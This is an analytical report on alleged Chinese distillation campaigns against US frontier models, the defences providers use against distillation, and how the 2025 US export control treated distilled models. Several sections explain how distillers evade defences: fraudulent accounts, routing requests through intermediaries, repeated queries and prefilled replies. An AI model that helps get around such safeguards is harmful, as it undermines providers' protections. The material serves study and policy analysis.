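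According to Anthropic, the companies disguised who was using Claude and found other ways to get access when it blocked them. It names each company "with high confidence" and says that, in some cases, other firms saw the same actors on their platforms. Outsiders can't check this, because the logs are private. Some of the accounts also carried requests from unrelated customers, so the counts depend on how well Anthropic separated out those requests. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips.

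In June 2026 Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba's Qwen lab had carried out the largest campaign against it so far (Fedasiuk, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy organisation SCSP, puts the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. SCSP describes these and the earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Anthropic reported further campaigns in September, and OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt, partly by people associated with Moonshot, to extract protected reasoning from its models.

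### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies went further than Anthropic in describing what the companies had gained, calling distillation "the critical core" of their model development.

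The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can collect a lot of data and gain little from it, as the Berkeley researchers did in 2023 with ChatGPT's conversations. To show that distillation was the core, the agencies would need evidence of what the models could do without it.

Their entry on DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025. Most of the alleged teachers came out later:

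| Alleged teacher | Public release | First DeepSeek version it could plausibly have taught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | original V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | updated V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
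| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2, late 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | end of September 2025 | V3.2, final version, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any product names. The first may be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and the second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025. So at most three of the twelve could have contributed to the original V3 and R1.

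The agencies' statement makes sense only if "R1 and V3" includes later versions. DeepSeek could plausibly have used the Gemini previews to train the updated R1 of May 2025, and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, mentions claims made at the time that DeepSeek had taken data from Gemini. DeepSeek could hardly have used GPT-5 and the two latest Claude models to train any version before V3.2. Those three models also fall outside the agencies' period, which ends in mid-2025, so either the period should run to the end of that year or the models don't belong on the list.

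This weakens the agencies' point about cost. DeepSeek said that training V3 cost $5.6 million, and the agencies call that figure misleading because it doesn't account for the data acquired through distillation. But the figure is for the original V3, and at least nine of the twelve models came out too late for their outputs to be used in training it.

The advisory also leaves the origin of R1's reasoning unexplained. After R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its hidden reasoning traces, as the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. OpenAI's reasoning model at the time was o1, which isn't on the agencies' list for DeepSeek. The listed models that predate R1 didn't write long reasoning traces. DeepSeek may still have used o1, but the advisory doesn't support that claim.

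The list for Moonshot has a different flaw because it includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Developers can distill that model without an OpenAI account, so they don't need a false one.

### Chinese documents and Chinese replies

Reuters has gathered evidence that doesn't depend on American companies' logs. In November 2026, it reported on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times published the report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe Chinese researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, and Chinese companies building software to automate the work.

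In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, a food-delivery company, reported using GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate programming agents.

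These researchers published their methods, so there is little doubt that the practice occurs. But the published projects are much smaller than the alleged campaigns and reveal little about how Chinese companies built their flagship models. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, mainly to get cheap models into factories, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. This is a weaker claim than the awareness the American agencies allege, but it does not contradict them.

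The Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the next day. The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) translates the response. The ministry called the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It accused the United States of a double standard, because American developers have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP. VOA reports that Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that architectural changes, not distillation, had improved its Kimi K3 model.

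Chinese officials conceded slightly more in private. They had discussed the matter with American officials in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side made no concrete commitment but, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters, was open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property.

The charge of a double standard is partly fair. In *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones. Those are open-weight models, however, so Nvidia didn't need to deceive anyone to use them. A better example is xAI, the developer of Grok. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly." The American agencies list Grok among the targets of Chinese distillation, but they don't mention that xAI has distilled a competitor's closed model. In the American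 accounts, the Chinese campaigns stand out for their scale and deception.

### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length. Suppose that each produced 4,000 tokens of output, and that output cost $15 per million tokens:

- tokens collected: 16 million × 4,000 = 64 billion
- cost: 64,000 million × $15 per million = $960,000

So the three campaigns together would have cost about $1 million. The same assumptions give the following estimates for each company, with Alibaba's later campaign added:

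| Company | Exchanges | Estimated output tokens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.6 billion | $9,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 14 billion | $204,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 52 billion | $780,000 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 115 billion | $1.7 million |

Both assumptions could be far off. Lambert guesses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. At $15 per million, that would cost between $2.3 million and $6 million. The estimates also leave out the text sent to Claude, which is extensive when an agent works on a large program. But the companies may have paid less than the list price, and the agencies say the companies did save money.

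Pre-training uses far more than 64 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 230 times as many. The estimated $1 million is about a sixth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. Tim Fist, of the American think tank Institute for Progress, told a House committee that comparable American models had cost about ten times as much as V3. The campaigns would have cost less than 2% of a budget that size.

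But developers use distilled answers mainly in post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. They need far less text for that. The set DeepSeek used to train R1's six students had 4.3 billion tokens, a fifteenth of the estimate for the three campaigns. Olmo 3, an open American model Lambert helped to build, used 20 billion tokens of worked examples in post-training. Lambert considers ten times that amount reasonable, so he accepts that Moonshot's and MiniMax's collections could have improved their models noticeably.

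A developer could train on all this text cheaply. One pass over 64 billion tokens with a model of V3's size takes 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 64 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.14% of a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the cost per token that DeepSeek reported for V3, the pass would cost about $24,000, a fortieth of the price of the answers.

Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and that the campaigns therefore strengthen the case for restricting chip exports. Judging by the arithmetic, though, training on the answers takes few chips, although the reinforcement learning that usually follows takes many more. Lambert sees buying answers as a substitute for chips, because a company that can't get enough hardware can pay to use somebody else's. A former Alibaba engineer made a similar point to Reuters, saying that once an American model has answered a hard question, a Chinese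 team can use the answer repeatedly.

### How much the campaigns explain

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position between the two, saying that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American capabilities.

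Sokhansanj doubts that distillation is the main cause of the three companies' success, citing Anthropic's figures. If it were, one would expect the company with the most Claude exchanges to have the strongest models, yet DeepSeek had by far the fewest and its models are among China's most powerful. The argument is incomplete because the figures cover only Claude. DeepSeek may have collected much more from OpenAI, which has been accusing it of distillation for over a year.

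Lambert also regards DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible and thinks a small team probably ran them as an experiment. The exchanges can't be dismissed on their number alone, because Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a model's maths with only 1,000 traces. However, their model had not yet been trained to reason at length. DeepSeek already had R1, so it had much less to gain from traces that teach a model to start reasoning this way.

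Lambert's better argument is that another company's answers can't replace a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that developers use a teacher's answers early in post-training to start off a skill the model lacks, but most of the work comes afterwards, in reinforcement learning. He expects the teacher's contribution to shrink as developers put more compute into this stage. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which fits the capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues measured. He doubts the agencies' claim that data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shaped Kimi K3, because Fable 5 came out too soon before K3.

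Fedasiuk favours sanctions on companies that run such campaigns but thinks Washington overrates the campaigns' effect. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and says Moonshot developed its own method for running groups of agents. He thinks stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not halt it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start a model reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes one developer that had tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor. Distillation gives companies in that position a shortcut to reasoning traces.

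Some of this disagreement comes from lumping together different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation would soon affect updates to existing models, because these depend on post-training. Restricting computing power would do more damage to the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. Distillation could therefore matter a great deal to how quickly a company adds a skill such as coding with tools, and much less to the underlying model. Calling it "the critical core" of development overstates its role, but it was more than "negligible" for the companies that collected tens of billions of tokens.

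The history of the gap gives the agencies little support. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The Chinese models were about 26 points behind in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025. So nearly all the narrowing came before or shortly after the first campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened during 2025 while the campaigns were under way. Chinese companies may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have widened further without the campaigns. SCSP warns that the scores can't separate gains due to Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation.

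### What evidence would decide it

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, as Fedasiuk reports. A reliable watermark could show that a developer trained on a model's answers, but not how much the training improved the developer's own model, or whether the developer had bought the answers or downloaded a public collection of them. Fedasiuk wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to be able to make that distinction itself, since the government has so far relied on the accusing companies' own analysis.

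American providers had tightened their defences by the autumn of 2026, but the effect on Chinese models is hard to isolate. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that the lag of Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to nine. On one widely used index, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Anthropic's best 65. But the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres in the same month, American companies had released stronger models, and the index had changed its tests. Chan's distinction can help separate some of these effects. If the loss of distilled data is the main problem, minor updates should slow down first. Delays that affect only new flagship models would point to a shortage of computing power.

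A controlled experiment would be better. Anthropic keeps logs of at least some of the exchanges, so it or CAISI could train an open-weight model on the answers that MiniMax received and compare it with a copy trained the same way without them. Both copies would then need the same amount of reinforcement learning, because an early advantage might disappear during it. DeepSeek's test with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model came close to this design, but it used a small student and DeepSeek's own model as the teacher.

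Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI should also study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether it passes on or removes safeguards. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The Berkeley study found that students picked up some of ChatGPT's caution, though it tested only toxic language and not, for example, help with weapons. Sokhansanj also suggests that CAISI check whether existing open-weight models offer the same benefit as a closed one. Training a third copy of the student on answers from the best open-weight model would test this. If it did as well as the copy trained on Claude's answers, the Chinese companies would lose very little by being cut off from Claude.

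## Selling outputs without passing on the capability: what providers have tried

A rule that restricts a model's weights but not hosted access to it relies on providers being able to sell the model's outputs without passing on its capability. Providers have tried to do this by returning less of what the model computes, altering or marking the text, and checking who requests it.

### Withholding token probabilities

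Early APIs commonly returned token probabilities, which developers used to gauge a model's confidence in its answer. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used such data to recover the final layer of some commercial models, so for a time API access exposed a small part of their weights. Many providers have since limited the probabilities to a few top tokens or stopped returning them.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out how much a shortened list conceals. A customer who sees the scores of the K likeliest tokens knows that no hidden token scores higher than τ, the lowest score shown. In a vocabulary of V tokens, the hidden ones could together have any probability between zero and

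U = (V − K) e^τ / (Z + (V − K) e^τ)

where Z adds up e^score for the visible tokens. Take the four-word teacher from the Australian example and show only its two best scores, 8 for Canberra and 5 for Sydney. U is then 8.7%, while the hidden words really have under 2%. In a Qwen model with about 152,000 tokens and 20 visible scores, U averaged 91%, so the customer learns little about the full distribution.

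Nie and colleagues then tested whether this protects a skill. They trained a small Qwen model on school-level word problems (GSM8K), which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to pass the improvement on to a fresh copy of the original model.

| What the student received | Student's score | Share of the teacher's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top few probabilities, on the questions only | 8.8% | 12% |
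| All probabilities, on the questions only | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 worked solutions as plain text | 43.0% | 96% |
| Worked solutions and probabilities | 45.7% | 103% |

The first two students never saw the teacher work through a problem, so the test probably understates how useful probabilities for whole solutions are. But the last two rows show that a customer who already has the solutions gains little from the probabilities. On programming tasks, the first three figures in the right-hand column were 46%, 44% and 100%. The teacher and student each had only 0.6 billion parameters and started from the same weights, which makes copying easier than it would be for a competitor. Withholding probabilities does little harm to most honest customers, but it can't protect a skill that can be copied from the text alone.

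### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now return a summary of the model's reasoning trace instead of the full trace, which deprives distillers of the most useful training text. This also prevents honest customers from checking the full trace to find out where the model went wrong.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested models from all three companies and found that these protections failed to keep the reasoning ability from a student model. Summaries are still somewhat useful because they make distillation more work and can stop passwords in a trace from leaking.

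Providers could go further and shorten the answers, but customers are often paying for the full answer. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs its steps, and a distiller needs the same steps to train a model on proofs. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a provider could remove those steps without losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

### Altering the text so that it teaches badly

A provider that has to return the working can try to spoil it as training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, introduced the best-known method. Because the provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, it uses a small model as a stand-in:

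1. It calculates how the stand-in's weights would have to change for the stand-in to get worse at a chosen task, such as school maths.
2. It makes a second copy of the stand-in and moves the weights a small step in that direction.
3. At every token it runs both copies and gives a bonus to tokens that the worse copy finds likelier than the original does.

Training on the favoured tokens pushes a student towards the worse copy. The teacher picks each token with a probability proportional to

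exp(log p(token) / T + λ Δ(token))

where p is the teacher's own probability, T the temperature and Δ the bonus, which is negative for tokens that the worse copy finds less likely. The provider sets λ. At zero the teacher writes normally, and higher values do more damage to the student and to the teacher's own answers. Suppose "Sydney" has a bonus of 2 in the Australian example and the other words have none. At T = 1 and λ = 0.5, the teacher's chance of writing "Sydney" rises from 4.7% to 11.7%, and it misleads the honest customer more often as well.

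Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature until the text became useless for training. When they raised the temperature, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before its students did worse than an untrained one. The teacher kept 70% accuracy with antidistillation sampling, which is still a heavy loss from the 91% or so it normally scores on GSM8K.

Later methods try to reduce this drawback. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer so that its text is misleading as training data for students. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher finish without interference and then rewrites the trace. A small model reduces the trace to its main steps, software merges some of them, and the teacher writes up the result in dense, formal prose with the original answer attached. The paper compares the three methods using a 7-billion-parameter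 teacher and students that include a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test on many subjects, in which guessing gives a score of roughly 10%.

| Defence | Teacher, GSM8K | Student, GSM8K | Teacher, MMLU-Pro | Student, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 66.3% | 50.8% | 30.1% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7% | 28.4% | 33.8% | 19.4% |
| DOGe | 91.8% | 61.9% | 50.3% | 24.3% |
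| Answer-then-Edit | 90.7% | 19.0% | 50.8% | 9.0% |

Another rewriting method, in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), also brought a student close to guessing on MMLU-Pro.

The unchanged teacher score for Answer-then-Edit is a little misleading, because the method copies the final answer but deliberately obscures the explanation, which some customers also want. The rewriting also roughly doubles the processing. Li and colleagues report that the traces became at most 6.2% less natural, compared with 27% to 47% for antidistillation sampling. However, a chatbot rated the naturalness, and text that reads smoothly to a chatbot may still be hard for a person to learn from. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defences have to measure fluency and usability as well as the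 teacher's accuracy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also aims to prevent distillers from recognising the altered passages.

The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, leaked in March 2026. It showed that the API was adding descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions, apparently to contaminate any training data collected from them.

### What it means to break a defence

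The scores in the table depend on how hard the distiller tries. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, point out that nearly all published tests assume somebody who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. They propose that every test should specify its opponent in three respects:

- the query budget, which is the number of requests the distiller can make
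- the data budget, which is the number of different prompts the distiller has
- the interface profile, which covers what the API lets a customer send, what the provider does to the output, and what the customer receives

They then retested antidistillation sampling with the models Savani and colleagues had used. The data budget was 5,231 GSM8K problems. They tried five strengths of the defence, all of which left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. Under the first interface profile, the customer sends a prompt and gets text back. Under the second, the customer can also write the opening of the model's reply. DeepSeek's API offers this option, and Anthropic removed it from Claude with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

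In the original kind of test, the defence lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. A somewhat more careful distiller recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without extra requests or a different interface, and the student then did better than an undistilled one at all five strengths of the defence. When the distiller could make at least twice as many requests as there were problems, the three mildest strengths gave almost no protection. The second interface profile added about five points to the student's score. With that profile and the larger request budgets, the defence had almost no effect at any strength.

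A provider can't easily solve this by limiting requests. The defence makes the teacher wrong more often, so honest customers have to ask again. Libon and colleagues estimated how many requests an honest customer would need to get correct answers and gave the distiller the same allowance. When the defence was set to higher strengths, that allowance was enough for a nearly complete recovery.

Javaheri and colleagues tested the same defence on students that had also received the further training that usually follows distillation. Settings that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30% made almost no difference to the final student. A setting that reduced it by 86% still made a difference, but mainly because the student had learned from a very bad teacher. Both groups used small models and maths problems, so the exact figures may not hold for frontier models. Neither group tested Answer-then-Edit,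 whose strong results come from the kind of undemanding test that Libon and colleagues criticise.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

A watermark lets a provider recognise its text later, but leaves the text as useful for training as before. In one common design, the system uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into a green and a red list at each step, and the model slightly favours green words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a different design, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words would do equally well, Claude normally chooses between them with a random number. The watermark instead derives that number from a key and the last few words. Anthropic says that readers can't notice the difference and that the watermark has no practical effect on quality, speed or price.

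In 2024 Sander and colleagues found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the watermark's word choices, an effect they called radioactivity. According to *DITTO* (2025), it can be detected even if only a small fraction of the training data is watermarked. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes the test for the green-list design. The tester feeds watermarked text to the suspect model, records the word it predicts as most likely at each point, and counts how many of those words are green. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the tester scores 10,000 predictions. A model that wasn't trained on watermarked text should predict about 5,000 green words, give or take 50, and would reach 5,200 by chance in only about one in 30,000 tests.

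That calculation holds only under certain conditions. A model may repeat a green word because the word is already in its context, so the tester has to exclude those cases. If the provider didn't apply the mark token by token, a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs but writes much like the teacher will also choose too many green words. Since a third party can imitate a watermark, a mark in a model's text doesn't by itself prove where the text came from.

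Newer tests need less access and cover more kinds of distillation. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's answers and the owner's key, so it works on a closed student. The test scores the words where the model had several plausible choices, because training leaves the strongest trace there. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to a teacher that only grades a student's work, as in the marking scheme of Hong and colleagues. The mark passed to the student through the grades alone. It remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more than further training did.

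Marking a model's outputs doesn't hinder a student model trained on them. *TextSeal* (2026) reports GSM8K scores of 81.0% for students trained on marked traces and 78.8% for students trained on unmarked ones, and doesn't treat the difference as significant.

Claude's watermark is also weak in code, which often has to be exact and so leaves few free choices to carry the mark. Moonshot and MiniMax both sought code. Short or factual passages also carry little of the mark, and a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026 for future models, so it can't be among the watermarks that Bessent mentioned in July. The mark contains no information about the customer, so the provider still needs its own logs to connect a student model to a particular false account.

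### Checking who is asking

Account-level defences monitor and restrict customers without altering the model's outputs. Providers set quotas, look for coordinated activity across accounts, and close accounts that break their terms. These checks delay some honest customers, and a few will lose their accounts by mistake.

Simple usage limits on each account wouldn't have stopped the largest reported campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. If its almost 25,000 accounts were equally busy, each had about 26 exchanges a day, which a programmer using Claude can easily exceed. To stop such a campaign, the provider has to notice that the accounts belong together.

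Javaheri and colleagues therefore expect defences that examine many related requests to work better than those that judge one response at a time. They conclude from public reports that the existing ones probably detect campaigns only in hindsight. MiniMax's campaign is a partial exception, since Anthropic noticed it while it was still running. When requests come through an intermediary, an identity check on the account holder identifies only that intermediary. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek sent requests through third-party services that hid their origin.

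### What a regulator could require

Watermarks can help prove distillation after it has happened, while the other defences aim to prevent it or make it harder. A provider can use account records both to cut off a campaign and later to show who ran it.

According to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?*, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, although the code of practice that Anthropic signed is voluntary. Providers must also offer a means of detection. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises that models released in the EU from that date will support marking at launch.

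The EU requires marks so that people can recognise AI-generated content, but a provider could comply with a mark that a model trained on its outputs would not inherit. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, wrote in late November that most people still couldn't test for Claude's mark because AI companies keep the detectors and keys private. A regulator that wanted evidence of distillation would need access to the keys, a prescribed test for suspect models and a limit on the rate of false accusations.

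Account-level duties are easier to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a provider verifies its customers, keeps logs and reports distillation campaigns. A duty to sell text that nobody can distil would be much harder to write, because the regulator would have to specify the query budget, the data budget and the interface, and retest whenever the provider changed its API. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence tested against a weak attacker can be worse than none, because companies and governments may rely on it and stop looking for a better one.

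A provider can, however, decline to sell a particular capability at all. Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer cybersecurity queries, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that this foiled a rival developer's attempt to improve its own model's cyber skills. Security specialists with legitimate purposes lose the help too, which may be acceptable in a dangerous field. As long as the refusals work, there is good reason for an access-based rule to treat such a service differently from the weights, because anyone holding the weights could train the refusals away. There is much less reason to do so for general reasoning and coding, because customers pay for outputs that show those abilities, and no published defence has reliably kept a determined distiller from learning them without spoiling the product. To limit the transfer of these abilities, a rule has to control who gets hosted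 access.

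## The US export control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

The first US export control on model weights deliberately did not cover hosted access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published it on 15 January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it also required an export licence for weights, under the export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. A distilled student model could avoid both the control's protection for weights and its compute threshold. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so nobody found out how well the control worked.

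### What the control covered

4E091 covered the parameters (all the values a model learns in training) of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. An exporter needed a licence to send them to any country. BIS would normally approve licences for 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and refuse them elsewhere. Companies based in those places or in the United States could store these parameters in most other countries without a licence if the facility met security conditions.

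BIS worried that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do, because weights are easy to copy. But BIS wanted foreign customers to keep using the same models through apps and APIs, on which the rule imposed "no new restrictions". It thought hosted access could spread the technology's benefits while limiting the danger.

That plan assumed customers with hosted access couldn't easily build comparable models. BIS reasoned that a hostile country might reconstruct a model's architecture and code but could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips. In the same month, DeepSeek released six models distilled from R1, which needed very little extra compute because other companies had already pre-trained the base models.

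### Which operations counted

BIS counted a model's initial training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not "the collection and curation of the input training data". In its overview of the control, BIS does not mention distillation or synthetic data, which is text generated by a model for use in training.

A distiller who buys answers through an API is collecting data in the ordinary sense of the word, so the purchase adds nothing to the count. It is less clear what applies to a developer that runs its own teacher, since generating text is not quite the same as collecting or curating it. However, the amounts are small. If a teacher with 200 billion parameters writes 64 billion tokens, the earlier estimate for the three campaigns against Claude, it uses

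2 × 200 × 10⁹ × 64 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

or about 0.03% of the threshold. Ten trillion tokens, enough to pre-train a student from scratch, would still use only 4%.

Training the teacher took far more compute, but there is no reason under BIS's definition to count it toward the student's total, because it trained a different model. An American developer could therefore have exported a small student model distilled from its own unreleased teacher without a licence under 4E091.

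### Published weights and models built on them

The control didn't apply to published weights, however much compute was used to train them. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that US export rules generally don't cover published software and technology. BIS also thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

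BIS exempted closed models that companies made by training published weights further, if the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was a fixed number of operations or 25% of the number needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever was higher. BIS's overview gives the fixed number as 2 × 10²⁵, while the law firms ArentFox Schiff and Perkins Coie give 2.5 × 10²⁵.

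Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A company that privately added 1.5 × 10²⁵ would have a model above the 10²⁶ threshold but would not need a licence. If it added 3 × 10²⁵, it would exceed the allowance and the new weights would come under control. Distillation uses far less than either amount. A developer could train a model of V3's size on 64 billion tokens about 1,400 times within the lower version of the allowance.

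BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model, since nobody would have much reason to steal them. An exporter compared the operations used to train its model with the number needed to train one as capable as the best published model. Distillation makes the second number hard to determine. For example, a published student model might have been trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, while a developer without a teacher would have needed 2 × 10²⁶ to match it. If the student's own total is the number needed, the exemption would have had no effect, because the control started at 10²⁶. If the higher figure is correct, every closed model trained with fewer than 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have been exempt. In that case, a distiller could have ended the licence requirement for some closed models by publishing a good enough student, although BIS planned to have the AI Safety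 Institute and the Department of Energy advise on such cases.

### Weights trained outside the United States

An export control normally applies to things that leave the country. A foreign direct product rule extends it to things made abroad with American technology. BIS wrote one for model weights. It applied when a data centre outside the United States trained a model covered by 4E091 on advanced chips subject to US export rules, which can include chips made abroad with certain American technology. The model's weights then became subject to US export rules as well. The developer could keep the model where it was but might need a licence to send the weights to another country.

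BIS added a note saying that covered weights stayed covered after fine-tuning, quantization "or other techniques" of post-training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. The note is more naturally read as covering altered copies of a model, not new models trained on its answers, because fine-tuning and quantization both start from a copy of the controlled weights, and someone who distils through an API never has one. A lawyer might still call distillation one of the "other techniques", so the note is the part of the rule that comes closest to covering it.

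### Three students under the rule

The rule would have treated three student models very differently even if their developers all worked outside the United States and trained each one on 64 billion tokens of answers from the same controlled model.

| Student | Operations counted | Result under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model of DeepSeek V3's size | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | not controlled |
| Much larger closed model | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | controlled if trained on chips subject to US rules |
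| Model with published weights | any number | not controlled |

Training the V3-sized student takes about 3% of the threshold compute, nearly all of it in pre-training. Its developer could send the weights anywhere without a licence under 4E091, even if it had trained the student on American chips. The developer might have broken the rules on buying those chips, but that would be a separate offence, unrelated to the teacher.

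The larger student is controlled because of its own pre-training. If its developer had left out every answer from the American model, the total would have fallen by less than 0.1% and the weights would have needed the same licence. (The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open-weight one could also have applied, with or without distillation.)

Neither the size of a published student model nor the choice of teacher affects how the control treats it. Anyone can obtain the published weights, including the governments that BIS wanted to stop from obtaining the teacher's. BIS accepted this risk for open-weight models in general, citing their usefulness to researchers and small companies. Its stated reasons do not address how developers trained the models.

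4E091 covered a distilled student model only if it would have covered the same model trained without distillation. A stolen copy of the teacher's weights, by contrast, would have stayed under control even after the thief fine-tuned it. The rule therefore did not treat distillation as equivalent to holding the weights, and it put no new control on the teacher outputs used to train students. A separate order extended licensing to hosted models in June 2026.

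### How the control ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes the abandoned controls on weights as the first of their kind.

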